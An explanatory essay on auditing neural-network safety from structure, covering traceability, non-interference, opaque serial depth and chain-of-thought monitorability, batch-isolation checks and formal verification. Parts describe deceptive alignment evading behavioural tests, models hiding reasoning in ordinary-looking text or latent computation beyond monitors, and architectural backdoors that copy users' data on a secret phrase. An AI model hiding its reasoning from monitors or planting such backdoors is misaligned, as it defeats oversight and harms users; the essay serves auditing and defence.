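# Can safety properties be audited from the structure of a learned neural network?

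## Structure in designed and in trained systems

A structural audit examines the inside of a system rather than only its outputs. Engineers audit conventional software this way because a designer chose each part and recorded what it was for. For a neural network, people specify the general form and a training procedure, which then sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network behaves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. What an auditor can still establish about safety depends on which level of the structure they examine and how safety is defined.

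### Tracing each part to a purpose

*SWE-052*, a rule in NASA's software handbook, shows how an audit by structure works when people have designed the system. It requires project managers to keep two-way links between requirements, known hazards, design components, code, tests and defects, which teams can record in a table. An engineer might follow the links from a requirement that a spacecraft land safely on its own to the part of the design that combines the sensor readings, then to the landing code, and finally to the simulated landings that test it. If a link is missing along the way, somebody forgot something.

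Reading backwards matters more for safety. The engineer picks a piece of code and asks which design element it serves, and which requirement that element serves in turn. Code without a parent counts as extra functionality. NASA calls parts without a source "orphans", and the project team has to discuss with the assurance staff whether the system needs them. If it does, the team adds the missing requirement to the record. So a part that nobody can explain is a finding in itself, even if every test has passed. (Certification rules for aircraft software ask for similar links, and for evidence of how much of the code the tests exercise.)

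These links give the auditor a claim to check each part of the code against, but they do not prove that the code is right. A landing routine can trace perfectly to its requirement and still contain a bug. A trained network comes with no such claims, so by NASA's standard all of its numbers are orphans. Each number does have a cause, because small adjustments to it during training reduced the error on the examples. But that cause is the same for every number in the network, so it does not distinguish a number that helps to recognise a stop sign from one that does nothing.

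### The graph, the weights and the circuit

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines a neural network as a directed graph without loops. Each node performs an operation on numbers, and each arrow carries the result of one node to another. Input nodes hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Output nodes hold the answer, such as a score for each possible label. A typical node in between multiplies every incoming number by a constant, adds up the products, adds one more constant, and passes the sum through a simple function that bends it. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. A node with inputs x1 to xn then outputs

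relu(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b), where relu(z) = max(0, z).

Nodes like this are called units or neurons, and those between input and output are called hidden units. The constants w and b are the weights. To train the network, a program runs it on an example, measures the error, moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this very many times.

A neural network has three levels of structure, and much confusion about auditing comes from conflating them. The *computational graph*, or architecture, is the operations and the paths along which data can flow between them, excluding the values of the weights. Engineers normally write it by hand, and a person can read it. The *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Anyone with the file can read their exact values, but they have no labels explaining what each one does. A *learned circuit*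 is the part of a trained network that carries out a given behaviour. No file lists it, so researchers have to infer it, for example by disabling connections to see which ones the behaviour depends on.

Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that researchers trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A person would add the digits and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break numbers down into waves. Researchers understood this method only afterward. They could not have found it in the network's graph, since the same graph trained on other data would have learned a different method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

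Circuits also don't line up with the components that engineers designed. Sharkey and colleagues review attempts to explain networks one neuron, one layer or one attention head at a time (an attention head is the component of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text). Neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. An auditor therefore can't simply go through the engineers' list of components and determine what each one does.

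### Three meanings of "learned architecture"

People use the phrase "learned architecture" for systems that were developed in different ways. It is usually a misnomer, because engineers fixed the graph and training set only the weights. Training may drive a weight so close to zero that the connection has no noticeable effect, but the connection stays in the graph.

In other systems, an automatic process also selected the connections, producing a *learned topology*. Pruning removes connections that contribute little, sparse training holds most weights at exactly zero while the network learns, and architecture search tries many graphs and keeps those that score well. Whatever an auditor can prove from a missing connection holds whether an algorithm removed it or an engineer left it out. But when an algorithm removed it, no design decision explains why the two parts it would have joined are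 separate, and another round of the same process might connect them.

The phrase "learned neural network" is also used loosely for networks that were never trained. A program generates their weights from a specification, much as a compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor. The stored weights can look like those of any other network, but for an audit such a network is nearly the opposite of a trained one, because each weight traces back to a line of the specification. The auditor still has to check that the translation was correct.

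### What an audit has to establish

A *safety property* is a precise statement of what the system must never do. Albarghouthi writes such properties as a condition on the inputs followed by a condition on the outputs, and takes an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and one's own is fast. This is meant to keep the system from overreacting to distant traffic. But proving the property would not rule out a sharp turn, because a turn could score even lower than doing nothing. Albarghouthi holds that finding the right properties is harder than proving them. He also regards complete correctness as out of reach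 for tasks such as recognising cats, because nobody can define the task mathematically.

The aircraft property, like all the properties in his book, constrains inputs and outputs but not the internals. A structural audit checks a property by examining the graph, the weights or the internal activations (the values that the hidden units take during a run), whereas a *behavioural test* runs the system on chosen inputs and looks only at its outputs. An auditor with *white-box access* has the full graph and weights and can do both, while *black-box access* allows only queries. One bad output is enough to show that a property fails, but good outputs cover only the inputs tested, and the aircraft property applies to infinitely many. Barez and colleagues add that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training while aiming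 at something else. That is a good reason to want evidence from the internals, but it does not show that such evidence can be obtained.

The aircraft property is also about one run at a time, in that a single bad run refutes it. Clarkson and Schneider gave the name hyperproperties to properties that only make sense across runs. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) gives *non-interference* as a typical example, which means that one input, or one user's data, cannot affect a given output. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) states a simple form that an auditor can check: any two runs that agree on the permitted inputs must produce the same observable output. Suppose an assistant serves two customers, Alice and Bob. A reply to Alice may look harmless and still depend on what is in Bob's file, and an auditor would need a second run with the file changed to find out.

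Self-composition is a standard way to turn such a question back into one about single runs. The auditor puts two copies of the program side by side and treats the pair as one larger program. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies this method to neural networks, and also uses it for global robustness. Robustness means that a small change to the input does not change the network's answer. Checking this across all possible photographs requires comparing pairs of runs, but for small changes to one fixed photograph it is a single-run property, because the auditor already knows the right answer. Self-composition doubles the number of nodes to analyse.

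A language model that picks its words partly by chance can give Alice two different replies to the same question, so it fails the simple form of non-interference even if it never reads Bob's file. One remedy is to treat the random numbers as inputs and hold them fixed. Another is to require a weaker property, which *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* also describes. For any two runs, there must be a third with the same permitted inputs and the same outputs as the first, and the same secret inputs as the second. This means that any reply Alice sees must be possible whatever Bob's file contains. Under this weaker property, however, the file could still change how likely each reply is.

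### A path that carries nothing

Non-interference is the property for which reading the graph looks most promising, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows how far that gets. It has inputs x1, x2 and x3, and two outputs, y and z. The input x2 feeds only z. For y the network computes

h1 = x1 + x3
h2 = x3
y = h1 − h2

with no ReLU for the moment. Say that x3 is Bob's data, and that neither x2 nor x3 may affect y.

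x2 cannot affect y, because the graph has no path from x2 to y and each node computes its value only from the nodes with arrows into it. This holds for any values of the weights, including values after further training. It assumes that the graph is a complete picture of the running program, with no side channel such as shared memory.

The graph shows two paths from x3 to y, one through h1 and one through h2, so an auditor who had only the graph would have to report a possible leak. But the two contributions cancel, since y = (x1 + x3) − x3 = x1, and Bob's data has no effect on y. Changing the weight that multiplies h2 from −1 to −0.9 leaves the graph the same but gives y = x1 + x3 − 0.9·x3 = x1 + 0.1·x3. With x1 at 1, moving x3 from 0 to 10 then moves y from 1 to 2. A missing path therefore proves independence, but when a path exists, only the weights can show whether there is a leak.

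The two versions of the network also show why the kind of property matters. If x1 and x3 lie between 0 and 1, y is at most 1 in the original network and at most 1.1 in the altered one. Both therefore satisfy the single-run property "y stays below 1.2", but only the original satisfies non-interference.

Exact cancellation is also fragile. Training moves weights in small steps and would rarely reach exactly −1. If the weight stopped at −0.998, each unit of x3 would shift y by 0.002. Strict non-interference would then be false, and an auditor would have to argue about whether the shift was small enough. Nonlinearities in a real network also make the answer depend on which inputs are considered. If the weight is exactly −1 and both hidden units have a ReLU, y still equals x1 as long as x1 and x3 are not negative. But with x1 = 1 and x3 = −5, both hidden units output zero, so y is 0 instead of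 1. A tester who tried only non-negative inputs would miss this leak, as would an analyst who read the weights correctly but overlooked the ReLUs.

### Units without fixed places

A module's position in a designed program is usually informative, but a unit's position in a network is arbitrary. Swapping units h1 and h2, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function exactly the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such changes. ReLU units can also be rescaled. Since relu(c·z) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its constant b by c, then dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the function unchanged.

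*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts the redundancy in a ReLU network's weights. A layer of d units has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten units), plus one free scaling factor per unit. The rescaling does not work for smoother activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, though Zhao and colleagues note that all the signs of a tanh unit's weights can be flipped. Attention allows even more freedom, because a head compares positions using the product of two weight matrices, and that product stays the same if one is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse.

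An auditor therefore learns nothing about a unit's purpose from its position in its layer or from the size of one of its weights, since rescaling could make that weight a hundred times larger without changing the network's output. Nor can an auditor use unit numbers to carry a map of one trained model over to another. But an auditor can work with quantities that reordering and rescaling leave unchanged. In the small network above, one such quantity is the effect of x3 on y, which is the sum, over both paths, of the products of the weights along them: 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites a proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing the function it computes. Exactly when those conditions hold is still unknown.

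Networks with more units than they need can vary in further ways without changing the function they compute, and this variation is harder to work around. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with a single hidden layer, where a group of surplus units can be active but cancel out in the output, much as x3 does above. The paper compares networks by a table of how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs, a common way to judge whether two systems represent inputs similarly. These tables could be nearly uncorrelated for networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated for networks that computed different functions. The paper also gives conditions under which selecting the solution with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, but an auditor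 usually receives a network that someone else trained and cannot assume it meets those conditions.

Even a network without surplus units may not give each concept a unit of its own. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which many concepts share the same units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small ReLU networks, including one that had to store five features in two dimensions. If each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the network can give them overlapping directions and tolerate some interference when they do. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each. *From Approximation to Emergence*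 (2026) notes that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones, which would help auditors if it held in practice. A unit that responds to several features does not prove superposition, however, because the features may have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the units, as Shi and colleagues point out. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is fundamentally true of large language models or merely a useful way to think about them.

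## Proofs that hold for any weights

An auditor can prove some things about a network from its computational graph without looking at the weights. The missing path from x2 to y in the small network was one example. The graph also limits how long a chain of reasoning can get, since no result can depend on more operations in a row than the longest path leading to it contains. Both facts remain true after any amount of further training.

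### The longest unreadable path

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. Information moves only upwards through the stack. Later passes can use values stored from earlier ones, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom layer only as a written token. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the stack provides, the model has to write out some of its working. Many current models do this in a *chain of thought* before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

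Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number. They first treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations. An operation may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or it may apply a simple function such as the ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. Since many different circuits compute the same function f, the depth of the network is the smallest depth that any of them achieves:

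Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

C ranges over circuits that compute f and have size at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, this would be a poor measure, because a very large lookup table can give the right output for every input at low depth. The definition also assumes a fixed, ordinary number of bits per value.

The next step is to mark some nodes as readable. For a standard language model these are the tokens, including those in the chain of thought. Each readable node is a function of the readable nodes before it, and that function has a depth. The model's *opaque serial depth* is the largest of these depths, which is the length of the longest chain of computation without a step a person can read.

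Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable for a real network. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and splitting up the large operations in the network's own graph produces such a circuit. The algorithm starts at a readable node and searches backwards, depth first. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to the largest depth among its inputs, and it stops following a path when it reaches another readable node. A sum of n numbers has depth log2 n, rounded up, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

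Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (1), adds the four products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
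- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which makes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The calculation doesn't use the weights, so if every weight were zero, the bound would still be 9, even though the output would be constant and the true depth would be zero.

The same procedure works on Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose code and weights are public. The smallest one analysed, with about a billion weights, has 26 layers. Of these, 22 use at most the last 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four use the whole text of T tokens and take 151 + 2·log2 T steps each. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add another 48. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the total is 22·169 + 4·181 + 48 = 4,490 steps, and doubling T would add only 8. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, takes 11,662 steps at its maximum of about 128,000 tokens, which is only about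 2.6 times as many steps for 27 times as many weights.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, drafted these calculations from the code and the researchers then checked them by hand, which can take hours for a new architecture. They also published a calculator that reads the program directly and finishes in seconds. It gives a depth of 5,728 for the smallest model, about 28% too high, because it misses shortcuts such as including the constant b in the preceding sum instead of adding it in a separate step. An overestimate is harmless here because the true depth is still below it.

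### What other designs allow

The bounds differ far more between designs than between sizes of the same design. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and T the length of the text. In a transformer whose tokens are readable, an opaque path can pass through the layers only once, and each layer adds about log T + log D to the bound. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so a path can also run along the entire text. A model with a *latent* chain of thought feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing its thoughts out, so a path can pass through all the layers again for each of K unwritten thoughts. The table omits constant factors and gives a hypothetical example with L = 50, D = 4,096, T = 131,072 and K = 10,000.

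| Design | Growth of the bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L·(log T + log D) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T)·log D | about 1.6 million |
| Transformer with latent chain of thought | L·K·(log T + log D) | 14.5 million |
| Model with an unreadable memory that it reads and rewrites between queries | no bound in terms of L, T and D | – |

The figure for recurrent networks can be much too high. Mamba, a recurrent design, normally updates its state one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel with only logarithmic overhead. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Depth is a property of the function a network computes, so an auditor who sees a loop in the code still has to check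 whether the function can be computed without it.

The effect of other design choices is less clear. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on one and got 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model with a similar number of weights in use. They concluded that mixing experts probably reduces depth, but the comparison is weak because their model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they evaluated it on texts of 512 tokens instead of 128,000. In later results from the same calculator, the mixture-of-experts model had the higher figure. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which is a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which is not. All these figures are upper bounds,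 and some may be looser than others.

### Who decides what is readable

All of these numbers depend on which nodes someone marked as readable, and no formal definition determines which nodes qualify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking for evidence in whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's content alone, and in how training shaped the node. If training mostly pushed the node to imitate human writing, its words probably mean roughly what they mean to people. Training a model to solve hard problems weakens this argument, because it also rewards chains of thought that are useful to the model, whether or not a person could follow them. They think this effect is still small in current models but could grow.

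Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replace this judgement with a rule. They call a node *natural-language-rooted* if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce the node's outputs in pre-training, the first stage of training, by imitating material that people can understand. Code and images count as well as prose.
- The developer has not since widened the range of outputs, for instance by adding invented tokens or passing on blends of several tokens.
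- The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.

They add that these conditions rule out training that treats the tokens as continuous numbers and sends error signals back through them from later steps.

The last of the three conditions closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to encode a model's hidden state as a long passage of text and another to decode it, then place the pair between reasoning steps. The system would appear to think in language, but the text would only encode unreadable numbers. Under this condition, such passages don't count as readable, so the system gets a high depth.

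The paper uses the term *NLS depth* for opaque serial depth measured between natural-language-rooted nodes. A developer can calculate it before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned way of running the model, so it can inform the decision about whether to build the model at all. By contrast, testing how informative the chain of thought is requires a finished model, and the result depends on the choice of tasks.

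To make this possible, the rule ignores ordinary post-training, meaning the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. The NLS depth therefore stays the same even if reinforcement learning reduces the chain of thought to gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible but decided against it because that would encourage developers to train it to look like clean English, which might make it less honest. As a result, a low NLS depth shows only that long reasoning has to pass through tokens of a certain origin, not that anyone can follow those tokens.

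It also means that an auditor can no longer determine a model's NLS depth from its graph alone. Two models could have identical graphs but different NLS depths if one developer had trained the tokens to stand for hidden states and the other had not. An auditor who receives only the graph and the weights would have to rely on the developer's account of how the model was trained.

For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues obtain a depth bound of 1,954, less than half of the earlier 4,490, with the same text length, model and choice of readable nodes. The bound is lower because they count operations differently. Their circuits may use any function of two 32-bit values as a single operation, so one step can multiply, add and apply a ReLU, and each 32-bit value can hold two of Gemma's 16-bit values. They also calculate some quantities alongside the main path instead of on it. A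 depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. For models with secret architectures, they recommend reporting the depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method and effort for both.

By their count, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights in use, and would double only every three to four years if training budgets keep rising as they have. A model that took 1,000 latent reasoning steps would be 1,000 times as deep as one forward pass, so even a rough calculation would be enough to detect a switch to latent reasoning.

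Smaller differences are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs a long procedure twice to rescale a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure has no learned weights and could hide little, if any, reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, another open model, whose extra depth comes from a learned recurrent mechanism, but they think this depth is probably less worrying than the same amount from stacked layers.

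### DiffusionGemma's two depths

DiffusionGemma shows how much the choice of readable nodes can matter. This Google model, released in June 2026, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current draft, which a person can read, and one vector per position, which a person cannot read. Each vector blends the likely tokens for its position, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them.

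Engels and colleagues calculated its opaque serial depth both ways. If the vectors count as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 of the ordinary Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted it. If everything that passes between steps counts as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut it to about a third.)

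To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers limited what the vectors could carry. They kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3% and flattened the rest, and scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not drop. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even at the earliest steps, more than 85% matched or resembled the final token in that position or a nearby one, so the vectors mostly carried draft words. Keeping the eight most likely tokens instead also preserved performance, but many of those tokens had no obvious connection to the final text. They may have been noise, though the researchers could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

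This is good evidence about DiffusionGemma, but relying on it makes the lower figure a different kind of claim from the Gemma 3 bounds. The figure of 608,016 follows from the graph and holds for any weights, while 23,571 also depends on the vectors being readable, which Engels and colleagues showed by experiment on one set of weights. They warn that other training choices, such as a lot of reinforcement learning on final answers, could make the vectors much more opaque, and the graph would not change. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a deep model because its blended vectors are not natural-language-rooted. They accept that researchers can often tell what the vectors encode, but doubt that this will work as well in larger models.

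Someone who reads only the finished text can also miss a step that mattered. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence similar to Fibonacci's and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it. The answer depended on the 3, but an auditor would have to save the intermediate drafts to see it.

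### The depth of Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in its new model, Astra. In this design, also called a looped transformer, the model runs a block of layers several times before it writes a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Several of the experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further.

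Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered on X. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as writing that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

The right question is how deep the model is, since we learn little from knowing only that it loops. Sheffield and colleagues point out that two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and don't by themselves suppress visible reasoning. If Pachocki's statement is accurate as a claim about opaque serial depth, Astra is far from having a latent chain of thought with thousands of steps.

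Outsiders cannot check whether the statement is accurate, because OpenAI has not published either model's graph. It is also unclear what "depth" means. It could be the number of layers, counted once per loop, or the depth of a circuit. If the number of loops varies, it could refer to the typical number or the maximum. It also matters whether a later token can use the results of an earlier token's final loop. In one variant of the looped design, which shares stored values between loops, the opaque path grows with the length of the text, and counting the layers in one forward pass would not capture this growth.

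Comparing Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023, may also hide a more recent jump in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the historical pace, even a doubling would have taken several years. They also note that Astra's chain of thought is much harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Greater depth might explain this, but they say the cause is unclear.

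Outsiders can test how well Astra solves problems when it writes no reasoning down. That measures something closer to what people worry about, but the score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the ability, and it would not reveal the depth of the graph. OpenAI could make the claim checkable with little effort, because the DeepMind calculator needs a model's code but not its trained weights. An outside evaluator could run it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the ratio of Astra's result to that of an open model such as Gemma. According to Kahn, Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture.

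### How much room a bound leaves

A model can do a lot of computation even within a correct bound of a few thousand steps. A circuit can add a million numbers in 20 steps, and it can run any number of computations in parallel without becoming deeper. A model may also use far less depth than its graph allows. The bound limits how many sequential steps the model could take in one unreadable stretch, but it doesn't show what the model computes there.

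Nobody has shown that any dangerous piece of reasoning needs more depth than current models have. Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that certain problems require depth. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve some problems reasonably fast that no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a standard form of planning as an example. But such results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish whether a particular plan to deceive would fit into 4,490 steps. Sheffield and colleagues hope that many worrying actions are hard without long opaque reasoning, but they accept that some are not. Depth is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for declaring one of them safe.

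A model can also pass through a readable step and misreport its reasoning there. The definition requires a token at that point, but nothing in the graph guarantees that the token reflects the model's reasoning accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer could hide information in ordinary-looking text that no reader could detect. Tests can look for hidden content, for example by rewording the chain of thought. This should destroy any private code, so performance should fall if the model relied on one. The result applies only to the weights tested, and further training could change it.

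### Isolation between users

Proofs of non-interference avoid the problem of readability, because the auditor only has to know whose data could have reached which output. For example, a company that serves a model to many people keeps its chips busy by running several users' requests through the model together in a *batch*. Alice and Bob may then share a forward pass, and each expects the other's request not to affect their own output.

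*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could break this isolation by adding a few operations to the graph. The added operations do nothing until a request contains a secret phrase, and then they copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss them, since a tester doesn't know the phrase. But the connection that carries the stolen data is always in the graph, even if somebody retrains the model from scratch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) explains that malicious graph structures generally survive retraining.

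The check by Küchler and colleagues tracks which positions in a batch could have influenced each value. Looking for paths between nodes would not help, because the graph of a served model typically holds the whole batch in one large table, so every user seems connected to every other at the level of whole operations. The check labels values with a pair (min, max), the lowest and highest batch positions whose data could have influenced them. Suppose Alice is at position 0 and Carol is at position 2. Alice's inputs start with the label (0, 0) and Carol's with (2, 2). If an operation combines the two, the result must have the label (0, 2). If every part of Alice's output has the label (0, 0), nobody else's data could have affected it.

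The check proves a property about pairs of runs without running anything twice or making the second copy of the network that self-composition needs. The proof holds for any weights because the labels do not depend on them. But the check can raise false alarms. The label (0, 2) also covers Bob's position, even though Bob contributed nothing. The check would also flag a path whose contributions cancel, as x3's did in the small network.

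When Küchler and colleagues ran the check on models from Hugging Face, the largest public collection, they found more than 200 that leaked information between users, apparently by accident. The leaks came from *dynamic quantization*, which saves computing time by rounding numbers to a coarse grid whose spacing the program chooses as it runs. If the program bases the spacing on the largest value in the whole batch of requests, one user's data changes how it rounds everyone else's. As a simplified example, suppose the grid has 127 steps between zero and the largest value. If the largest value is 1, the program rounds Alice's 0.30 to about 0.299. If Bob's request raises the largest value to 10, the steps become ten times larger and the program rounds Alice's 0.30 to about 0.315.

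That violates non-interference, though a shift in rounding reveals far less to Alice than the contents of Bob's file would. Developers often add quantization after training, so the published version may let one user's input affect another's output even if the trained model does not. An auditor should therefore check the graph that the server runs. Other researchers had already found a similar leak in some mixture-of-experts models, where each expert picks the tokens it will process from the entire batch, so Bob's tokens can take places that would otherwise have gone to Alice's.

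The proof covers only the graph and relies on assumptions about the system around it. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server assembles the batch and returns the outputs correctly, and that the compiler turns the graph into instructions for the chip without adding anything. They also assume that the size of a request reveals no secrets, and that the server leaks nothing when it stores values between passes. They do not address leaks through timing or hardware. A model could therefore pass the check, and Alice could still see Bob's reply if the server sent it to her by mistake.

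## Proofs about particular networks, trained or written

A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so a program can try to prove that it has a stated property on every input in a stated set. This is called *formal verification*. It can settle questions that can't be settled from the graph alone, such as whether two contributions cancel. But the proof covers only those weights, so it no longer applies if the network is trained further.

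### Bounds and cases

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = relu(x)
h2 = relu(−x)
y = h1 + h2

The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is at most 1.5. *Interval bound propagation*, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit in turn. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. No x makes h1 and h2 both equal 1, but the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

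Splitting the problem by the sign of x solves this. If x is at least 0, then h2 is 0 and y equals h1, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, then h1 is 0 and y equals h2, which also lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y is always between 0 and 1 and the property holds.

In a larger network, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. A case that fixes this for every unit makes the network linear, and the largest value of a linear function is easy to find. The trouble is that n units have 2^n on/off patterns. Many of these patterns are usually impossible, and a verifier can stop splitting a case once its bounds are good enough, but sometimes that doesn't help. Suppose the network has n inputs between −1 and 1, each with its own pair of units as above, and y is the sum of all the units. The true maximum is n, and the verifier has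 to prove that y is at most n + 0.5. An input whose sign is fixed adds at most 1 to the interval bound, and any other input adds up to 2. A case that fixes k signs therefore has the bound

k + 2(n − k) = 2n − k,

which is at most n + 0.5 only if k = n. Every case has to fix every sign, so there are 2^n cases, or more than a billion for 30 inputs. A person who noticed that the network treats its inputs separately could prove the same thing with two cases per input, or 60 in all.

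Modern verifiers avoid many splits by using *linear bound propagation*, which keeps more information than an interval does. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, the x terms cancel and leave 1, which proves the bound without splitting. For n inputs, the same method gives a bound of n. In deeper networks the lines fit less tightly and errors build up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split some cases.

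No known method avoids the exponential growth in every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a given counterexample quickly, but a method that always quickly found one, or showed that none exists, would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that have resisted them for decades.

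The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle asks for true-or-false values of variables a, b, c and so on that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each clause gets a unit of this kind, and one output is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second output rules out in-between values such as a = 0.5, because relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

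### The verification competition

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for choosing how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. The distant-aircraft property in the first section comes from this set. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units, so its hidden units have about 2·10^90 possible on/off patterns. Checking one property originally took between seconds and days, and some checks did not finish.

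Current tools can verify these networks easily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and these networks are evidently far from it.

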